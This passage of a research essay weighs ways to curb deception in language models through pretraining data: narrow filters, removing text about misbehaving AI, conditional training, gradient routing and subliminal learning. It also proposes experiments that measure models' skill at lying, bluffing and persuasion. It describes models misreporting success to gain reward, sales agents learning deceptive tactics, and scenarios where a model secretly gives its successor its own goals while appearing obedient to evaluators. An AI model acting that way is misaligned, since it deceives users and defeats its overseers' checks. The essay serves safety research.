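Chen, Fang and colleagues also recommend basing rewards on facts that a program can verify, and grading a model's intermediate steps as well as its result. Both would help where graders can check the work. The code experiment shows the limit of such checks, because a test can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none.

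Long tasks are harder. Suppose a model has to complete 20 steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If the grader can't check a report that says "everything worked", the simple rule implies that the reward for verified success must be at least 2.8 times the reward for the unverified report. With 50 steps, it must be about 13 times as large. The developer could reward the model for admitting failure, but Bottman and Oblomkov treat rewarding "I don't know" as the same problem in another form. If that reward is too high, the model learns to give up on questions it could have answered.

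In competitive tasks, the reward may depend on what another party believes. A bidding agent wins when the client thinks its offer is better, whether or not it is. In a simulation, the developer knows the truth, so an auditor like the one Ying and colleagues used could check each claim against the private profiles, and the reward could penalize falsehoods. This would probably catch a false delivery date, but it might miss a bid that misled the client using only true statements. Developers could also avoid competitive training, but they would lose a method that appears to improve general reasoning. *GameSmith* (2026) is an effort to scale up such training with synthesized games.

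The developer's control weakens further once customers use the model. A company might let a sales agent keep notes on which messages led to a purchase and revise its approach every evening. Purchases would then act as a reward that the developer had no part in setting. Ying and colleagues found that strategies learned under honest guidance often failed outside the situations that produced them, while deceptive ones carried over to new tasks. The developer could forbid deceptive sales tactics in its terms of use, but the agent would still learn from its sales figures.

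## Choosing a narrower filter and testing whether it worked

Developers can't stop a model from learning to exaggerate from a customer's sales figures, but they still choose its pretraining data. They could remove a much narrower set of texts than all depictions of deceit, or keep the texts and change how the model learns from them. Some of these options would make a model less able to deceive, while others would only make it less inclined to.

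### Removing instructions for deceiving

The narrowest option is to remove scam scripts, phishing templates and manuals on manipulating people. Such text probably makes up well below 1% of a corpus, so a developer could remove several harmless documents for every harmful one without losing much data. The filter would withhold know-how specific to deception, but a model could still infer that a false excuse would help it.

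Nobody seems to have tried this on a trained model. Chen, Fang and colleagues warn that curating pretraining data to reduce deceptive patterns often requires too many resources to be practical at scale. That seems too pessimistic for a narrow filter, since the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The objection is stronger for a filter that has to analyze the plots of novels.

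Some text with a bad reputation contains few instructions. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) notes that about 0.16% of the Pile is emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and suggests that models may have learned deceptive strategies from them. It presents this as a possible subject for research and does not test it. Most office email is about meetings and deadlines, even at a company committing fraud, and a message that helped to hide a debt may read like bookkeeping. A classifier trained to find instructions would keep nearly all of the emails. Removing the whole archive would be easy, but it would probably be more useful as an experiment than as a safeguard.

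### Removing text about misbehaving AI

A model playing an AI assistant may draw on what it has read about AI systems, including science fiction villains. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing that text makes a model behave better. This kind of filtering aims to change how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do.

They compared models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on about as much text. For one model, they used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI. They removed any document containing a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", but counted "robot" only alongside a negative word such as "kills". The list flagged 9.30% of the web text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents to keep the corpus the same size.

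Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor can give it the developers' goals, or give it the model's own goals and make it look obedient to evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

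The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives results for post-trained models that were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
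| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering helped, but good examples helped much more, and filtering on top of them added little. After post-training, the last two models differed by only two points. Without the instruction to be honest and harmless, the filtered model did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%. Tice and colleagues conclude that the gain doesn't justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

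A developer could also add the good examples late in training. When the team added 500 million tokens of them in the final 1%, the unfiltered model chose the bad action less than 1% of the time before post-training. After post-training, it did so 15% of the time without the extra instruction.

These results may overstate the benefit of the good examples, because the synthetic documents closely resembled the test. The scenarios without matching documents are a partial check, but the same language model wrote them in the same format. The team also trained only one model on each corpus. Oddly, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a personality test for traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned so little about what an "AI system" is that its answers drifted toward chance.

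Good examples didn't protect the models from harmful training either. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four main models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning, on 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions, left their choices about the same.

The scenarios' main limit for deception is that they measure what a model chooses to do, not how well it could lie. Tice and colleagues write that their measures "reflect propensities rather than execution".

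A developer could also remove documents about how AI systems are tested, so that a model would know less about how its developers check its behaviour.

### Keeping the text but changing what it teaches

In conditional training, a developer puts a label at the start of each document, such as "honest" or "deceptive", and later runs the model with the "honest" label in place. The model learns

P(next token | label, earlier text),

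so it can predict a swindler's words after one label and avoid them after the other.

Some labelling mistakes do less harm than filtering mistakes. A harmless novel wrongly labelled as deceitful still teaches the model about people, whereas a filter that made the same mistake would have removed it. Missed deceit is still a problem. If 12% of a corpus depicts deceit and the labeller catches 90% of it, about 1.3% of the text labelled "honest" will depict deceit. Conditional training, like the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining*, acts on the model's propensity to deceive. As Chen and colleagues note, it still teaches the model the harmful material, which a clever prompt might bring out.

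Rewriting is another way to keep the information. A language model could turn a phishing email into a lesson on how to spot one, which would help the finished model protect users. Maini and colleagues found that rewriting unsafe pages led to better refusals than removing them. But the lesson has to be fairly direct. Tice and colleagues also tried 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include admirable AI characters, such as a cheerful AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. Models trained on these stories chose the bad action much more often than models trained on the targeted documents. The team suspects that too much of the stories' text was plot and scenery. The targeted documents often showed an AI system considering the bad action and rejecting it, so they taught a model both what the bad action was and that it should refuse.

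The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more radical change. His "Scientist AI" would learn to explain why people write what they do, instead of learning to write like them. It would treat a lie in the corpus as evidence about the liar, not as an example to copy. It would still have to understand deceit quite well, so its safety would depend on having no aims that deceit could serve.

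### Approved and synthetic text

A developer could instead admit only text that passes a check. The Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text released by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, shows that a large corpus can come entirely from permitted sources. But the group chose the text by its licence, which does not screen out deception. The public domain includes *Othello* and many novels about adultery and fraud.

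Choosing training data by content would run into the same overlap as filtering. A model that had read only textbooks, repair manuals and computer code would be poor at dealing with people. Adding honest conversations could fix this, but would also teach the model to track what people believe.

Developers could use language models to write the missing conversations, including many misunderstandings but no lies. A related method is to remove an ability from one model and then train a new model to imitate it. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and others (2025), in which models trained this way matched models trained only on harmless data.

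However, text written by a model can pass on traits that no reader would find in it. Alex Cloud and others reported this in a 2025 Anthropic post and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, it preferred owls too.

Cloud's team found no such transfer between independently initialized models, which suggested that the two models had to share starting parameters, but later work contradicts this. In the post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had Google's Gemma 3 answer ordinary questions in a way that conveyed affection for a subject such as New York City or Joseph Stalin, then removed every answer that mentioned the subject, even indirectly. Models from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers.

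In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) again used lists of numbers, and varied what the "teacher" and "student" models had in common. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal, trained students on its numbers, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

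| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it was usually much weaker without one.

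To find what carried the preference, the team also counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random lists passed on 40–92% of the original effect in one family of small models, but only 5–36% in another. Where the effect survived, the preference lay partly in how often certain numbers appeared across thousands of lists. A filter that examines one document at a time couldn't detect this, because no single list is unusual.

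This is a reason to be very careful in choosing the model that writes or rewrites a corpus, because a developer may not be able to clean up its output afterwards. It doesn't follow that human-written text carries hidden deceit. Tang and colleagues studied mostly small models with simple preferences for animals, trees and colours. Nobody in this line of work has shown that a *skill*, such as keeping a false story consistent, can pass through unrelated text.

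### Confining an ability to a removable part

The last option is to train the model on all the data but try to store the unwanted ability in a part of the network that the developer can remove. The general method is called gradient routing, after the gradients the training algorithm uses to adjust each parameter.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of the parameters in each layer, and articles labelled as biology could adjust only those. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parameters so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

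This method tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. The team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model's knowledge of Spanish was about what an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialize in Spanish, training on the unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusted them too.

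Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology articles. This was the same amount as after the stricter of two data filters, which had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and about seven times as much as after a common unlearning method. The method being tested made training about 5–6% less efficient. However, the models were tiny, with 64 million parameters for those trained on stories and 254 million for those trained on Wikipedia.

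Two newer methods extend the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds several removable modules to each layer, so that a developer can switch on different abilities for different users. One such model approximated five separate models trained on filtered data. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with trained models built from many small sub-networks, called experts. They add new experts, train them on the hazardous text while the old experts train on general text, and then remove the new ones.

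On one model, Jin and colleagues' procedure and a light round of unlearning lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised it to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best competing method. The procedure keeps the removable experts attached during the developer's own post-training and cuts them out afterwards, so the comparison seems more relevant to that situation than to an outsider fine-tuning the public version.

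Tolerance of missed labels would be very useful when the target is deception, because labellers disagree about it so often. But Spanish and biology have their own vocabularies, which probably helps the reserved parameters specialize. With deception, the rest of the network would have to predict stories about misunderstandings while the reserved parameters were switched off, so it would also learn to model beliefs. Removing the reserved parameters might then erase information about forged letters but leave most of the abilities required to mislead someone. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering to facts supplied in a prompt.

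### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have trained models with and without deceptive text and then compared how well they deceive. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest in design, but it measures the choices models make, not their skill at deception. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) isolates the effect of novels by comparing two versions of BERT, an older language model, each trained on 2 billion words. Fiction improved the model's predictions of hidden words to do with people and their identities, but predicting a hidden word falls far short of tracking a false belief.

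The missing experiment would need at least four corpora: one unfiltered, one without instructions for deceiving, one without any depiction of deceit, and one without text that requires tracking false beliefs or opposed interests. Every model should train on the same number of tokens. Repeating some of the retained text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could distort the comparison when a filter removes a third of the corpus. Chen and colleagues instead drew their filtered text from a larger pool. If the broadest filter removed 31%, as in the rough estimate earlier, a corpus of 500 billion tokens would need a pool of

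500 / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 725 billion.

The two larger filters would also remove a lot of fiction, history and politics. Each therefore needs a control model, trained on a corpus with as much text removed from each topic as the filter removed, but chosen at random. If the filtered model and its control were equally bad at lying, the cause would be the loss of text on those topics rather than the loss of deceptive text in particular.

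That makes six corpora. Training three models on each, with different random seeds, would show how much results vary by chance. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, so 18 models would cost about $630,000, not counting labelling, testing and any reinforcement learning.

A team could run a much smaller trial first. Shilov and colleagues used very simple synthetic stories, for which they knew every label. The team could generate similar stories with many honest mistakes but no lies, train a small model on them, and check whether it could continue a story in which a character has a reason to lie. Success would be strong evidence that filtering can't withhold the basic idea of deception, though failure might only mean that the model was too small.

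### Three skills to test

*FANToM* (2023) already tests belief modelling in conversations, and *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) tests it in stories. To evaluate a filter, the tests should include both questions about characters who are honestly mistaken and questions about characters who have been lied to. The models should also answer basic comprehension questions about the same stories, so that poor reading isn't mistaken for poor belief modelling.

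Bluffing can use the betting game described earlier, with different stakes. If the pot is P and the bet is B, the best share of worthless hands to bet is

b = B / (P + B),

because the opponent then gains nothing on average by calling. With a pot of 100, that share is a third for a bet of 50, half for a bet of 100 and three quarters for a bet of 300. A model that had merely picked up a habit of bluffing might use the same share every time, while one that understood the game would adjust. Each model should also solve an honest problem that takes the same algebra, such as how often a footballer should aim left.

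Persuasion is the hardest to test, and it matters most. The model could try to convince a buyer that a used car has had only one owner, which would be true in half the sessions and false in the other half. At least some of the buyers should be people, and all of them could ask questions for as long as they liked and check the service record. Some sessions should continue over several days, because a filter seems most likely to weaken lies that have to hold up under suspicion.

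If about half the buyers believe the unfiltered model, the test would also need roughly 1,600 sessions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points in that share.

The same models should also try to spot other people's lies, in case filtering weakens detection more than deception.

### Inability, unwillingness and general weakness

A filtered model might fail to fool buyers simply because it has become a worse salesman. The true and false versions of each task separate these possibilities. Let F be the success rate when the claim is false and T the rate when it is true. The drop that is specific to deception is

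(F for the unfiltered model − F for the filtered one) − (T for the unfiltered model − T for the filtered one).

Suppose the unfiltered model convinces 70% of buyers when the claim is false and 80% when it is true. If the filtered model convinces 50% and 78%, the specific drop is 20 − 2 = 18 points. If it convinces 50% and 60%, the specific drop is 20 − 20 = 0 points, and filtering has made the model less persuasive in general.

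Another check is to compare models that are equally good at general text. Shilov and colleagues' model was slightly worse at this than the filtered models, which might have explained why it relearned biology slowly. They compared it with versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, when their performance on general text matched. A deception study could likewise compare its filtered model with an earlier version of its unfiltered model that is equally good at general text.

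Unwillingness needs a different measurement, because a model that rarely lies may do it well when it does:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

If an unfiltered model lies in 60% of sessions and succeeds in half of those, it fools 30% of buyers. A filtered model that fools only 10% might lie in 20% of sessions and still succeed half the time, which would mean it is less willing to deceive but just as able. Or it might lie as often as before but succeed only a sixth of the time, which would show a loss of skill.

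These figures can mislead if the filtered model attempts only the easy lies. Researchers should also tell every model to lie and that it is allowed to, then fine-tune each one on a few hundred one-line lies. These examples would show a reluctant model what the researchers want without teaching it much about keeping up a story. Adjusting the model's internal activity is a less reliable way to make it try. *The Secret Agenda* reports that some of the internal features adjusted in its experiments may affect how deception is expressed rather than whether it occurs.

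| False claims | True claims | False claims after the brief fine-tuning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse than unfiltered | About the same | Still much worse | The model lacks the skill |
| Much worse | About the same | About the same | The model was unwilling, or needed very little to learn the skill |
| Much worse | Equally worse | Still worse | The model is weaker in general |
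| About the same | About the same | About the same | Filtering didn't affect the skill |

The result in the second row has two possible explanations. Under either one, the filter gives a developer little protection, because a few hundred short examples are enough to bring the skill back.

### What would count for or against filtering

Researchers should repeat the tests after ordinary post-training and after heavier fine-tuning on 100,000 to 300 million tokens of novels, trial reports and scam scripts. That range covers the amount that restored medical fluency in one study and the amount that failed to restore biothreat facts in another. The unfiltered models should get the same extra training, because it would improve them too.

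The test needs two versions of reinforcement learning, one in which the reward function penalizes every lie and one in which some lies earn a higher reward. A filtered model that stayed honest in the first version would be weak evidence that filtering worked, since the unfiltered model might stay honest too. The second version would show whether filtering delays the first successful deception, and by how many attempts.

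In the best result for filtering, models trained on the corpus without depictions of deceit would be much worse than their controls at keeping up a lie under questioning, but about as good at honest persuasion. They would still be worse at lying after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning and a long period of training that rewarded lies. Even a shorter delay in relearning to lie would be valuable if it grew with the size of the model. Removing instructions might instead only make phishing emails less convincing. That would support using the narrow filter as a precaution against criminals, but it would not be a reason to trust the model.

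Any of three results would count heavily against filtering: models trained without text about deceit bluff at close to the right rate as soon as they learn the rules, they catch up with the unfiltered models after training on a few novels, or they get worse at detecting lies without a matching drop in lying.

A failure to reduce deception would be informative only if the filter had removed what it was meant to remove. Researchers would have to check the classifier's recall on hand-labelled documents, including long ones, before concluding that the idea was wrong. If only the broadest filter reduced deception, they should look first at how models trained on the filtered data handled true claims, because a model that can't follow what a buyer believes will also struggle to sell a car honestly.
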